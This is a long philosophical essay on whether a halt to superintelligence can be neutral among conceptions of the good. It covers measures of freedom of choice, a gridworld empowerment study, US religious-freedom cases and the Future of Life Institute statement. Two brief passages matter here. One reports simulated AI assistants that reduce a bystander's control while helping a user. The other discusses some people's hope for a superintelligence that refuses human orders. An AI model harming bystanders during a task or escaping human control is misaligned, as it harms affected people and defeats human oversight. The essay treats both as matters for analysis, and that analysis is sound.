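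Gains from trade suit people whose aims can be divided into parts. A settler, for example, might give up one star for two others. People who hold a river sacred and think it wrong to put a price on it have little to offer and will not accept anything in exchange for it. It also matters who receives the gains. Discussing markets in the comments on MacAskill's essay, Toby Ord pointed out that an outcome can be Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, even if one person has a great life and eight billion live in misery.

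A low risk of catastrophe is the strongest item, since dead people can't pursue anything. But even here, a pessimist who thinks most lives contain too much suffering to be worth living might not count a painless extinction as a catastrophe.

So the list comes close to meeting MacAskill's standard that each good should benefit a society whatever its people want, though the monks and the opponents of digital minds are exceptions. The benefits are far from equal, but his definition doesn't require them to be. The same increase in wealth does far more for settlers who need fleets than for hermits who need only bread.

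Readers on the forum also raised doubts about the lists. David Mathers, who had asked why anyone should be better at describing viatopia than utopia, noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power or wealth. This is a serious gap in any measure of a society's options, because a society could have all five primary goods while a single family made every important decision.

Wei Dai's doubts concern the second list, which includes cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Besides the disagreement over what makes an argument better, Wei Dai thought that most people lack the raw cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI would probably make this worse or not improve it enough. A solution would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with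 it. Wei Dai added that people hold moral views partly to compete for status, and that they seldom discuss this because admitting it is bad for their status.

Starting from the limits of people's intellectual capacity may be too pessimistic, since nobody has tried giving the whole population good teachers and plenty of time. But the disagreement over standards for good reflection affects measurement as well as debate, since nobody can measure how much of it a society does without first deciding what it is.

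### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice without mentioning ends at all. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, published in 1990, proposed three axioms for ranking "opportunity sets", the sets of options from which someone can choose:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two sets that contain only one option offer the same freedom.
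- **Strict monotonicity.** Two different options together offer more freedom than either alone.
- **Independence.** Suppose option z belongs to neither A nor B. Then A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A with z added offers at least as much as B with z added.

Although each condition looks fairly harmless, only one ranking satisfies them all if it must also be transitive and rank every set level with itself. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states that under this ranking, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if and only if #A ≥ #B, where # is the number of options in a set.

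Four possible futures are enough to show why. People might live mostly in cities (c), in villages (v), on space stations (s) or under the sea (u). Compare the set {c, v} with the set {s, u}:

1. By indifference, {c} ranks level with {s}. Add v to both, and by independence {c, v} ranks level with {s, v}.
2. By indifference again, {v} ranks level with {u}. Add s to both, and {s, v} ranks level with {s, u}.
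3. By transitivity, {c, v} ranks level with {s, u}.

Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. For sets of different sizes, strict monotonicity puts {c, v} above {c}, and adding s to both puts {c, v, s} above {c, s}. Repeating this step shows that adding an option to any set increases freedom. A set of ten options therefore ranks above any nine of them, and those nine rank equally with every other set of nine.

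Counting options doesn't require knowing what they are worth, so a supporter of open options could do it without judging anybody's ends. But it can give absurd answers. Suppose one treaty leaves ten futures possible. Everyone belongs to the same church in all ten, and they differ only in the date of the main festival. A second treaty leaves three: one of those church futures, a secular democracy on Earth, and thousands of independent settlements around other stars. By this count, the first treaty leaves more open, although nearly everyone would say the second does.

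Independence causes much of the problem. As single options, a universal church with a spring festival and a secular democracy rank equally. Under independence, adding the same church with an autumn festival to each leaves them equal, so a choice between two festival dates offers as much freedom as a choice between a universal church and a secular democracy. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes Pattanaik and Xu's admission that the "major failure" of independence is that it ignores how close or similar the options are.

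### Weights, ranges and kinds

Klemisch-Ahlert also doubts the axiom of indifference. She compares an option that guarantees someone enough food and every basic liberty with one that means starvation and severe restrictions. Under Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, a person with only the first option is exactly as free as a person with only the second. Applied to lock-in, the axioms would imply that a permanent tyranny and a permanent liberal democracy are equally free, because each leaves one future.

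Her first remedy is to give each option x a positive weight α(x) and add up the weights. A then offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if

Σ α(x) over the options in A ≥ Σ α(x) over the options in B.

If all the weights are equal, this is the same as counting. If each church future has a weight of 0.1 and the democracy and the settlements have a weight of 1 each, the ten festival dates add up to 1 and the rival treaty's three futures to 2.1. That is the answer most people expect, but the reason for it is bad, because the church future has a weight of only 0.1 even in the rival treaty's set, where it has no near-duplicates. Believers could fairly object that the weights treat their way of life as less valuable. To avoid explicitly valuing every option, Klemisch-Ahlert suggests using weights to reduce the influence of options that are unacceptable on grounds such as human rights.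 This requires less judgment, but someone still has to decide which options are unacceptable.

Klemisch-Ahlert proves a result that makes it look unlikely that anyone can avoid choosing weights. She considers every possible assignment of positive weights and shows that two sets compare the same way under all of them only when one set contains everything in the other. If each set has an option that the other lacks, someone can rank either set higher by giving enough weight to its extra option.

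A halt keeps open a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, but closes one in which today's patients live to see the cures superintelligence might find. A race may do the opposite. Neither set of options contains the other, so a supporter of a halt can't say that it preserves more options than a race without assigning weights to them. Without weights, one policy preserves more options than another only if it preserves all of the other's and at least one more. Even this assumes that extra options never make a set worse, which an ascetic who regards them as temptations would dispute.

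Another approach measures how far apart the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert represents each option as a point in a space with one dimension for each characteristic. The range of a set is its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. For three points that are not in a line, this is a triangle. A new option adds freedom if it lies outside the hull, but not if it lies inside. If the dimensions are the share of people who belong to the church and the share who live away from Earth, the ten festival dates all fall on one point, while the rival treaty's three futures form a triangle.

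But somebody has to choose the dimensions. If a believer adds a dimension for the date of the festival, her ten futures spread out along it. The units also matter, and Klemisch-Ahlert accepts that some dimensions may matter more for freedom than others.

Moderate options also add nothing to her measure when the extremes are already available. For example, if people can choose a world run entirely by AI or a world with no AI, adding a world in which people and AI share the work doesn't increase the measure. Part of her justification is that someone who chooses repeatedly can average the extremes by alternating between them. This makes sense for shopping, but not for a choice between permanent futures. She also justifies the measure by supposing that many people choose separately, so that their choices average out. That would suit a world of many communities better than a single decision for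 everyone.

Klemisch-Ahlert then combines number and range. A cautious rule ranks one set above another only if both criteria support this, so it leaves many pairs unranked. Her other rules settle conflicts by always giving one criterion priority, and somebody must decide which one.

In later work, which Ryan describes, Pattanaik and Xu took similarity into account. They sorted options into groups whose members all resemble one another, using as few groups as possible, and ranked sets of options by the number of groups. The ten festival dates form one group and the rival treaty's futures form three. This is probably the closest formal match to what people mean when they say a policy keeps very different futures open. But similarity depends on the observer. A secular observer puts all ten dates in one group, but Christians have quarrelled bitterly over the date of Easter, and a believer may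 think that nine of the ten futures get something essential wrong.

Ryan separates all these measures of how much freedom people have from measures of its instrumental value, or how far it helps them get what they want. On the simplest measure of instrumental value, a set of options is only as good as its best option, so someone who is certain about what she wants loses nothing when her other options disappear. The idea that everybody gains from open options therefore needs qualifying, because people who are sure of their ends gain only if the options include what they already want.

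Economists can allow for doubt or disagreement by using several preference orderings at once. The strictest version ranks option set A at least as high as set B only if A's best option is at least as good as B's on every ordering. This version fits MacAskill's argument from uncertainty well, since no single view of the good can settle the ranking alone. But if the believer gets what she most wants only from a halt and the patient only from a race, the rule can't rank the halt against the race. Weighted averages would produce a ranking, but people would then dispute the weights. Ryan notes that the problem resembles combining many people's preferences into one social choice, where impossibility results are not uncommon. Somebody also has to decide whose orderings to include.

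The philosopher Michael Garnett nonetheless defends counting in "Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets" (2016). He argues that liberals committed to neutrality between values should keep a purely numerical component in their rankings of liberties. Variety may also matter, but it should not replace the number. Some critics object that only variety matters, and others that nobody can divide liberties into countable units without taking an evaluative point of view. Garnett thinks both objections fail once it is clear why liberals value liberty.

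If neutrality requires giving some weight to the number of options, Garnett has an argument against anyone who discards options because they seem pointless. But the objection about units is much harder to answer for whole futures. Settling the galaxy could count as one future or as billions, one for each order in which settlers might reach the stars. A conservationist could likewise list a separate future for every combination of surviving species. Both lists are accurate, and the count will probably depend on which one a treaty's drafters adopt.

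### Empowerment, a measure without goals

AI researchers have a measure of control that also leaves out what anyone wants. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define "empowerment" as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states. Roughly, it measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that disappears once one knows what the agent did:

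I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the future state S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the actions A.

Suppose a woman stands in a circular hall with eight doors, each leading to a different room. She is equally likely to choose any of them, and she always ends up in the room she chose. Before she moves, an observer's uncertainty about where she will end up is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the observer knows her choice, none is left, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If somebody locks four of the doors, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It also falls to 2 bits if all eight doors stay unlocked but half the time she ends up in the next room clockwise instead of the one she chose. The observer still starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, but 1 bit now remains after learning her choice.

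When actions always have their intended effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it ranks situations exactly as counting does. It therefore also gives too much weight to near-duplicates. Eight identical cells score 3 bits, while a library, a chapel and a road out of town score about 1.6.

Yang and colleagues use "effective" empowerment, which is the mutual information given how people actually behave, rather than the maximum they could achieve. Taken literally, this measure favours restless people. If the woman always goes to the chapel, she has 0 bits because her destination is certain, even though the other seven doors are open, while someone who picks a door at random has 3 bits. The maximum version gives both of them 3 bits, so it is better for anyone who wants to treat settled and unsettled lives alike.

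An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without knowing her goals, which makes this an attractive way to help neutrally. Yang and colleagues tested how such help affects someone else nearby. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when they reach it a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and the bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training. For comparison, they trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help her reach it.

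They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
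| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Under every condition, increasing one person's empowerment reduced the bystander's in more than a quarter of the layouts. These figures measure how often the bystander lost some control, not how much, and they come from tiny artificial worlds. They refute the idea that a measure without goals must affect people equally, but they do not show that leaving goals out makes things worse. The assistants that inferred goals disempowered the bystander far more often in the last two conditions, and the difference in the first two was not statistically significant.

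The bystander lost control in fairly mundane ways. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. The second case counts as a loss only because the reference assistant acts at random and sometimes moves the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing in that case.

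Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight but acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Equal weighting also means treating a bit of control as worth the same to everyone, although a second open door matters much more to someone who wants to explore than to someone who only wants to reach the chapel.

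## Whether neutral reasons can excuse unequal effects

Neither a better baseline nor a better way of counting options will make a halt to superintelligence affect everyone equally. Its supporters can reply that it doesn't have to. Their argument needs three premises:

1. People can justify keeping options open without ranking one conception of the good above another.
2. A policy justified in this way wrongs nobody merely because its effects are unequal.
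3. The inequality is temporary anyway, because those who lose now can still win later.

If all three are true, supporters can say that the halt is neutral in the sense that matters. This argument doesn't defend every well-meant law, because it relies on the promise that those who lose now can still win later. A government that bans a pesticide may have neutral reasons, but it doesn't make that promise to farmers. The conclusion still goes slightly too far, since a policy can take a side without wronging anyone. A law against duelling, for example, takes a side against people who live by a code of honour.

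### Whether openness to revision takes a side

Wanting humanity to be able to change its mind seems to assume that minds ought to stay open. A similar problem affected how Rawls defended liberalism. According to *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism*, he declined to base it on the ideal of autonomy because a state that privileges autonomy as a whole view of life is unfair to people who don't share that view. A state that made reflection the purpose of public life would arguably be unfair in the same way.

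The Amish, a Christian community that keeps apart from modern society, tested this in court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when parents objected to a law that would have kept their children in high school. High school keeps a child's options open in the ordinary sense, since she can still farm afterwards but can also become an engineer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future of this kind. The parents thought high school would expose their children to pressure to conform and to "an environment hostile to Amish beliefs", a phrase repeated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The Court sided with the parents. Schooling that gave children more options threatened the community's future, because the community can't survive if enough of its young people leave.

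Still, a supporter of a halt can value humanity's power to revise a decision without thinking that revising one's beliefs makes a life better, just as a building code can require a fire exit without implying that people ought to leave the building. A halt requires people only to wait. A believer could remain certain through thirty years of it without being asked to reconsider. Her neighbours have a claim to a say in what becomes of the world they share, and that claim is a reason for the halt whether or not reflection is good for anyone.

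This reply suits some option-preserving policies better than others. MacAskill's sketch of viatopia includes cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. A school that sets out to make children want to question what their parents taught them favours questioning inherited beliefs over keeping them. People can therefore justify a halt without ranking conceptions of the good, but not a programme to make citizens more reflective, even if they describe both as keeping options open.

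### Loss without injustice

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, describes a well-ordered society as one united by a political conception of justice, without shared moral beliefs. Its citizens live by incompatible doctrines, some of which will lose followers. In response to this loss, Rawls drew on the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who held that there is no social world without loss. Genuine values conflict, so a society that makes room for some good lives has less room for others. A warrior aristocracy, for example, had a place for kinds of courage and loyalty that a peaceful democracy can't reproduce. Rawls thought people could regret such losses without concluding that their society was unjust, because any other society would have lost something too.

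This is enough to answer someone who argues that a halt wrongs him because it sets back his way of life, but it doesn't show that any particular loss is acceptable. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a just society, and nobody can really control how those influence belief. The drafters of a treaty, however, can often change a clause. If they defined superintelligence so broadly that the ban also covered a program for reading X-rays, pointing out that every social world has its losses would hardly justify the ban to patients.

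The philosopher Michael Pendlebury raised a subtler difficulty, which Lowry reports and accepts. Lowry divides neutrality of justification into a negative requirement, that the reasons for a policy don't depend on controversial claims about the good, and a positive one, that all reasonable members of society can appreciate the force of those reasons. If a policy meets the negative requirement but disadvantages one group, members of that group can reasonably find the reasons for it weaker than other people do, because for them the reasons have to outweigh a larger burden. If the burden is heavy enough, the policy may fail the positive requirement while still meeting the negative one.

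Lowry's example is the promotion of a national culture, which Tahzib also discussed. Kymlicka defends it by arguing that egalitarian policies need solidarity among citizens, which a state can create without excessive burdens only by favouring the majority's culture. Lowry thinks the result is still unfair to minorities, and that the state can meet the positive requirement only by adding a suitable set of minority rights. He denies that this restores neutrality of effect as a condition of legitimacy. In his view, unequal effects matter because people can reasonably give them weight when they judge a justification.

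Even survival, the reason for a halt most likely to be acceptable to everyone, can give some people a reason to oppose one. Suppose everyone agrees that a race to superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing all of humanity within five years. If it doesn't, it has a 30 per cent chance of producing a cure in time for a man who will otherwise die within those five years. The race gives him a 27 per cent chance of being alive at the end (0.9 × 0.3), and a halt gives him none. For his healthy neighbour, the race cuts the chance of being alive from near certainty to about 90 per cent. Both men want to live, which gives the neighbour a reason to accept the halt and the patient a reason to reject it. The patient may support it anyway for his children's sake, but he would be making a sacrifice, and the halt's supporters should admit that they are asking for one.

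Pendlebury's objection could also apply to laws against burglary. Burglars bear most of the burden of those laws, but nobody thinks this weakens the case for them. Lowry avoids this problem by counting only the weight that people can *reasonably* give to a disadvantage, though somebody then has to decide which complaints are reasonable. Pendlebury himself proposes "moderate neutrality", which permits non-neutral measures but puts the burden of defending them on their supporters. Among other things, supporters must show that a measure doesn't unreasonably violate impartiality, equality and consent.

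Kurtz (2007), in *Liberalism and Ethical Life*, objects that neutrality of justification does not hold the state accountable for how it interferes with the values people live by. She also rejects the opposite extreme, which would oblige the state to preserve the status quo among those values. She would permit interference only when the interference itself is adequately justified. Under this standard, governments would have to show that the world needs a halt, and also justify what the halt does to the patient and to anyone else it sets back. A neutral reason for the policy as a whole would only begin to justify those effects.

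### Purpose and effect in American law

American judges have dealt with a version of this question for decades, because laws with no religious purpose often burden one religion more than another. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), a South Carolina employer had fired a Seventh-day Adventist because she would not work on Saturday, her Sabbath. The state refused her unemployment benefits, saying she had turned down suitable work without good cause. Officials had nothing against her faith, but the Court still ruled for her. Justice Brennan wrote that making her choose between her religion and her benefits burdened her in the same way as a fine for Saturday worship. The state needed a compelling interest to justify that burden, and if it feared fraudulent claims, it had to show that no other kind of regulation would prevent them. The Court also counted it against South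 Carolina that its law already protected people who objected to working on Sundays.

Both sides in the case appealed to neutrality. Brennan thought neutrality between religions required the state to pay. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought the state had treated her like every other claimant who was unavailable for work for personal reasons. He thought the ruling forced the state to give religious people money it denied to others, though he would have let the state make an exception for her if it chose to.

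Harlan's view largely prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). A drug rehabilitation organisation had dismissed Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits because possessing peyote was a crime. Justice Scalia distinguished the "object" of a law from its "incidental effect". He held that a generally applicable law whose object is not to restrict religion doesn't breach the First Amendment's guarantee of free exercise merely because it makes a religious practice impossible.

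That is very close to the claim that unequal effects alone do not mean a neutrally justified policy wrongs anyone. But Scalia's reasons were largely about what judges should do. He argued that if courts had to grant exemptions, they would have to weigh the importance of every law against how central a practice was to somebody's faith, and objectors would ask to be excused from taxes, conscription and vaccination. He preferred to leave exemptions to legislatures, several of which had already made one for sacramental peyote. He accepted that this would put less common practices at a disadvantage, and called that an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government". Governments that draft a treaty are in the position of those legislatures, so nothing in *Smith* gives them a reason to ignore a burden they can see and could remove.

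Justice Blackmun argued in dissent that the Court should weigh Smith's claim only against Oregon's narrow interest in refusing an exception for ceremonial peyote, not against its whole interest in fighting drugs. By the same reasoning, a patient's complaint against a halt would have to outweigh only the danger of making an exception for the research that might cure him, not the whole benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Sometimes that danger will be just as great, but supporters of the halt would have to show this case by case.

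Congress disliked the ruling and passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 1993, which restored the compelling-interest test by statute, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Since a 1997 decision, that Act has bound only the federal government. Another Act, passed in 2000, covers land use and prisoners, and SCOTUSblog describes it as part of the same effort. *Smith* remains the constitutional rule, but the Court has narrowed it. First Liberty, a legal group that campaigns for religious freedom, says that *Fulton v. Philadelphia* (2021) tightened the definition of a generally applicable law without overruling *Smith*. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a Maryland school board had stopped letting parents withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ characters. The Court held that neutral, generally applicable policies may usually burden religion incidentally, but that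 a government must meet the strictest standard of review when the burden is like the one in *Yoder*, even if the policy is neutral.

The next test is a Colorado programme that pays for children to attend preschools their parents choose. Its rules forbid preschools to consider the sexual orientation and gender identity of pupils and parents in admissions, but Catholic preschools want to do so and still take part. When the Court took the case in April, it declined to consider overruling *Smith*, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Grants Review on When Religious Schools Can Be Excluded* (2026). The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026) reports that the state's lawyer told the justices in November that Colorado is "neutral toward religion", since every publicly funded preschool must meet the same conditions.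 The Catholic schools reply that Colorado lets other preschools give priority to disabled children and those from poorer families, and that their own enrolment has fallen by 20 per cent since the programme began. After the hearing, CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools* (2026) reported that the justices appeared to lean towards the schools.

A neutral purpose is usually a sufficient defence in American constitutional law, but exceptions repeatedly bring effects back into consideration. This is only a rough guide to the ethics of a halt, because the First Amendment singles out religion, and a secular patient who wanted a cure could not invoke it however heavy his burden. But the courts' treatment of exceptions applies more widely. A government that already excuses some people for secular reasons cannot easily claim that its rule is too important to excuse anyone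 else. If a halt exempted military research, its supporters would struggle to tell a hospital that no exception was possible.

### Which losses people can recover

Supporters of a halt may grant all this and reply that the burdens will not last, much like a loss in an election. The losing party accepts the result partly because the same people can stand again in a few years, on a date that everyone knows. A loss is recoverable in this sense if those who suffer it can later get back what they lost. A conception of the good can recover even if its supporters never do, because it may prevail a century later, long after everyone who hoped to live by it has died.

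Many losses from a halt would be recoverable in the stricter sense. An investor can put her money elsewhere and return to AI later, though probably with less money than she expected. A researcher loses years of work on the most capable systems but can take it up again. A young settler who has to wait twenty years for a ship can still travel to the stars. These losses aren't trivial, and these people never get the lost time back, but it is reasonable to ask them to wait, as a losing party waits for the next election.

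Ends with a deadline are different because a delay can put them permanently out of reach. The dying patient is the clearest case, and Barnett's objection that delay is not neutral rests on people like him. Other deadlines don't depend on anyone's lifespan. Suppose a conservation group believes that only far more capable AI could save a species of coral that will otherwise die out within twenty years. After a thirty-year halt, neither the group nor anyone who shares its ideal can save the coral. A supporter of the halt might reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy every reef. That may be a decisive reason to accept the loss, but the loss would still be permanent.

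A vow raises a less obvious problem, because its permanence can be the point of it. Two people who want to marry for life don't get most of what they want from a renewable five-year contract. Similarly, a community might want to hand its government to an AI steward that neither its members nor their descendants could ever dismiss, because they think self-rule is a form of pride. An interim rule against irreversible steps would let them appoint a steward on trial, but that would give them advice without the submission they want. The rule only delays their vow if it ends in their lifetimes, but if it lasts until everyone agrees, they may never be able to make it. Unlike a marriage, though, their vow would bind people not yet born, which is a good reason to treat it differently.

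A faith that regards openness to revision as an error is harmed while humanity is still deliberating. If growing up in a society devoted to questioning everything made a community of 10,000 people shrink by 2 per cent a year, when it would otherwise have stayed level, about 3,600 would remain after fifty years. They would be free to argue for their faith when humanity finally decided, but there would be far fewer of them to do so, and the families who had left would not come back just because an interim policy had expired. Rawls could say that losing members under free institutions is no injustice, and he may be right, but the loss would still be lasting. A halt alone might cause much less of it than a long reflection would, or even none, since the community might find that AI had been doing more to draw its children away.

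No policy can truthfully promise everyone that they can still win if one movement wants its creed to govern everyone for ever. If the eventual decision may include permanent rule, the movement can win later, but then everyone else who lost would have no later chance. If the decision may not include it, the movement has already lost. Patten argues that people who would deny self-determination to others have no claim to neutral treatment. That is a good reason to let this movement lose. But it relies on what people owe one another, and it supports a permanent loss, which this one should be, just as well as a temporary one.

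An interim period that keeps good outcomes possible also keeps bad ones possible, and a ruthless group may use the time to prepare. Those who lose out and have little money or organisation may formally keep their chance while others improve theirs.

### Whom the Statement on Superintelligence favours

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions hold. Scientists must reach a "broad" consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the plan must have "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both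 left and right.

Such broad support suggests that people can reach the same conclusion from very different views of the good, but it doesn't show that each of them had neutral reasons. The organisers' own reasons are mostly ones that nearly anyone could share, such as the risk of extinction, threats to national security and the loss of civil liberties. But in their press release, Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, they also look forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance". Someone who thinks digital minds would be worthier heirs to the Earth than human beings would not find that phrase neutral.

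Requiring scientists to agree that superintelligence would be safe favours people who fear a catastrophe and have time to wait. It works against patients who cannot wait and anyone who thinks the risk is small. This part of the condition can be justified without ranking ways of life, because almost everyone's plans depend on staying alive. But it gives scientists a good deal of power, since they decide when the evidence is good enough and how many dissenters are compatible with a "broad" consensus. A believer who thinks that only God should create minds gains nothing lasting from the condition, because her objection is not about safety and would remain after every scientist was satisfied.

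The word "controllably" is less neutral. In principle, a superintelligence could be harmless to people and still refuse their orders. Some people hope for this because they think it would be wrong to create a superior mind and keep it in service. The Statement rules out what they want, however safe such a mind would be. The organisers could answer that nobody knows how to tell a safe but uncontrolled superintelligence from a dangerous one, so control is for now the only evidence of safety that people can rely on. That would be a neutral reason, but it supports requiring control only until people can tell the two apart.

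Requiring strong public buy-in favours large groups over small ones, whatever they believe. It also favours people who are content with the prohibition, because its opponents have to build strong support while its defenders only have to stop that support from becoming strong. If "strong" meant two-thirds of the public, slightly more than a third could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. The believer benefits from this as long as enough people agree with her, for whatever reasons. If her community is 2 per cent of the population and everyone else comes to support lifting the prohibition, she loses, probably for good, since nobody may be able to undo superintelligence once it exists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.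 These figures measure support for the prohibition, but not how many of the 64 per cent would change their minds if scientists declared superintelligence safe, which the buy-in condition depends on.

Lifting the prohibition requires both conditions, so its defenders can keep it in place by blocking either one. The wording rules out lifting it before both are met but doesn't oblige anyone to lift it afterwards, and it sets no date for a review. The Statement is only a few lines long, and a treaty based on it could add an obligation and a review date. As it stands, it leaves people who want superintelligence a possible way to get it later, but no guarantee. There is a fair argument for rules that favour the prohibition, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken launch for everyone except people like the patient.

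### Exemptions and compensation

An exemption works when officials can separate the activity from the danger. Oregon could have allowed peyote at a ceremony and still prosecuted people who sold it on the street. But a superintelligence that a hospital builds to cure diseases might be just as hard to control as one that an army builds, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of a halt. A halt could still serve its purpose if it exempted less capable systems that only design drugs. The Statement would allow this, since it would prohibit only superintelligence, and its organisers want people to keep using AI tools on pressing problems. How much this helps the patient depends on whether such tools could find his cure, which nobody knows in advance.

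Communities that want less AI are easier to accommodate. Governments could let them keep it out of their schools and guarantee that nobody needs an AI system to vote, see a doctor or claim a benefit. But there may be a limit to how many people can be exempted. The Maryland school board withdrew its opt-outs after saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. Exempting a few communities places little burden on the rest of society, but that burden might become heavy if a third of the population were exempt.

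Compensation can help where an exemption would be too dangerous. When a government takes someone's land to build a road, it normally pays the owner, even though the road has a neutral purpose and the owner will use it too. It pays because one person should not bear so much of the burden of something that benefits everyone. The same reasoning applies to a halt. Governments could retrain researchers and fund other medical research on the diseases of people who had the most to gain from faster progress. They might owe less to an investor who put money in knowing that a halt was likely.

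Money is a poor substitute for many things a halt would take away. A person who hoped to merge with a machine doesn't want a pension instead, and a believer might regard payment for an offence against God as a bribe. Governments could fund better care for the patient and earlier access to experimental treatments. They could also pay to preserve his body after death in the hope that later medicine might revive him, though nobody has shown that this can work and he may find the idea repugnant. If he dies during the halt, governments could compensate only his family.

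## Comparative neutrality as the weaker claim

Compensation can reduce the losses from a halt, but it can't make the effects equal. Supporters can still make the weaker claim that a halt is more neutral than its alternatives. People often make such comparisons. If one newspaper gives the governing party 55 per cent of its political coverage and another gives it 90 per cent, readers can reasonably call the first more neutral, even if they think a neutral paper would give it half.

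### What a comparison has to specify

The full claim is that policy X is more neutral than policy Y among a stated list of conceptions of the good, from a stated baseline and by a stated measure. Anyone who leaves out the list, the baseline or the measure can later choose one that suits them.

For effects, let s_i(X) be the success of conception i under policy X, and b_i its success in the baseline. The effect of X on that conception is

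e_i(X) = s_i(X) − b_i

and X is more neutral than Y if its effects score lower on the chosen measure. One simple measure is the range, which is the largest effect minus the smallest. Another is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between each effect and the average effect. A third is the largest loss that the policy causes for any one conception.

The range and the standard deviation depend only on differences between effects, so they don't capture harm that falls equally on everyone. A policy that cost every conception 50 points would have a range of zero. Iwasa encountered a similar problem with the state that came closer to neutrality by providing an amount nobody wanted. The largest loss does count shared harm, but it doesn't capture favouritism that helps one group without hurting the others.

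One policy is more neutral in its reasons than another if its justification needs fewer contested premises. This is easiest to judge when one policy needs all of the other's premises and more. Suppose one treaty halts the development of superintelligence because superintelligence might kill everyone, and a second treaty does the same but also bans AI companions on the grounds that friendship with a machine is worthless. The second needs every premise the first needs, plus a disputed view of friendship, so the first is more neutral.

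Usually neither list of premises contains the other. A halt justified by fair process needs the premise that everyone is entitled to a say. Handing the future to a classical utilitarian AI needs the premise that only happiness matters in itself. Each looks like one premise but could be split into several, so counting premises doesn't show which justification is more neutral. A better measure would be the share of each conception's followers who can accept the justification. Fair process would probably score much higher, though not among theocrats, who would reject both.

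### Two readings of Raz

The claim that one policy is more neutral than another assumes that neutrality comes in degrees. Writers cite Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* both for and against this assumption. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) base their approach on Raz's remarks that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Iwasa uses the same book to argue that "we can neither achieve nor even approximate such neutrality".

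Both readings can be right if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a baseline. In Raz's example of Uruguay, sending one army ten trucks would have departed less from the country's earlier conduct than sending a thousand. But measured from all the help the country could have given, sending trucks to an army that was short of them might have brought Uruguay closer to neutrality. If nobody has a reason to prefer one baseline, Uruguay can say how far it has moved from each, but not that it has moved closer to neutrality as such.

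Raz may not have accepted the argument about baselines. The words Iwasa quotes begin with "claims that", which suggests that Raz may have been describing the argument rather than endorsing it. He would also have had little reason to say that neutrality comes in degrees if he thought "closer to neutrality" had no meaning.

Iwasa argues that no amount is equally far from what three people want. That argument concerns only exact equality, so some amounts could still be more partial than others. If the three want −4, 1 and 6, providing 1 leaves nobody more than 5 away, while providing 6 leaves one person 10 away.

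### Tahzib's three dimensions

Tahzib defines a state as more neutral the closer it comes to neutrality of justification, aim and effect. One extreme is a state that is completely neutral in all three ways, and the other is a state that justifies its laws by scripture, aims to spread Christianity, and ruins everyone who isn't a Christian. Tahzib thinks both are practically impossible, so every real state is partly neutral and partly perfectionist. He offers this definition as the most sympathetic account of an ideal he doesn't share.

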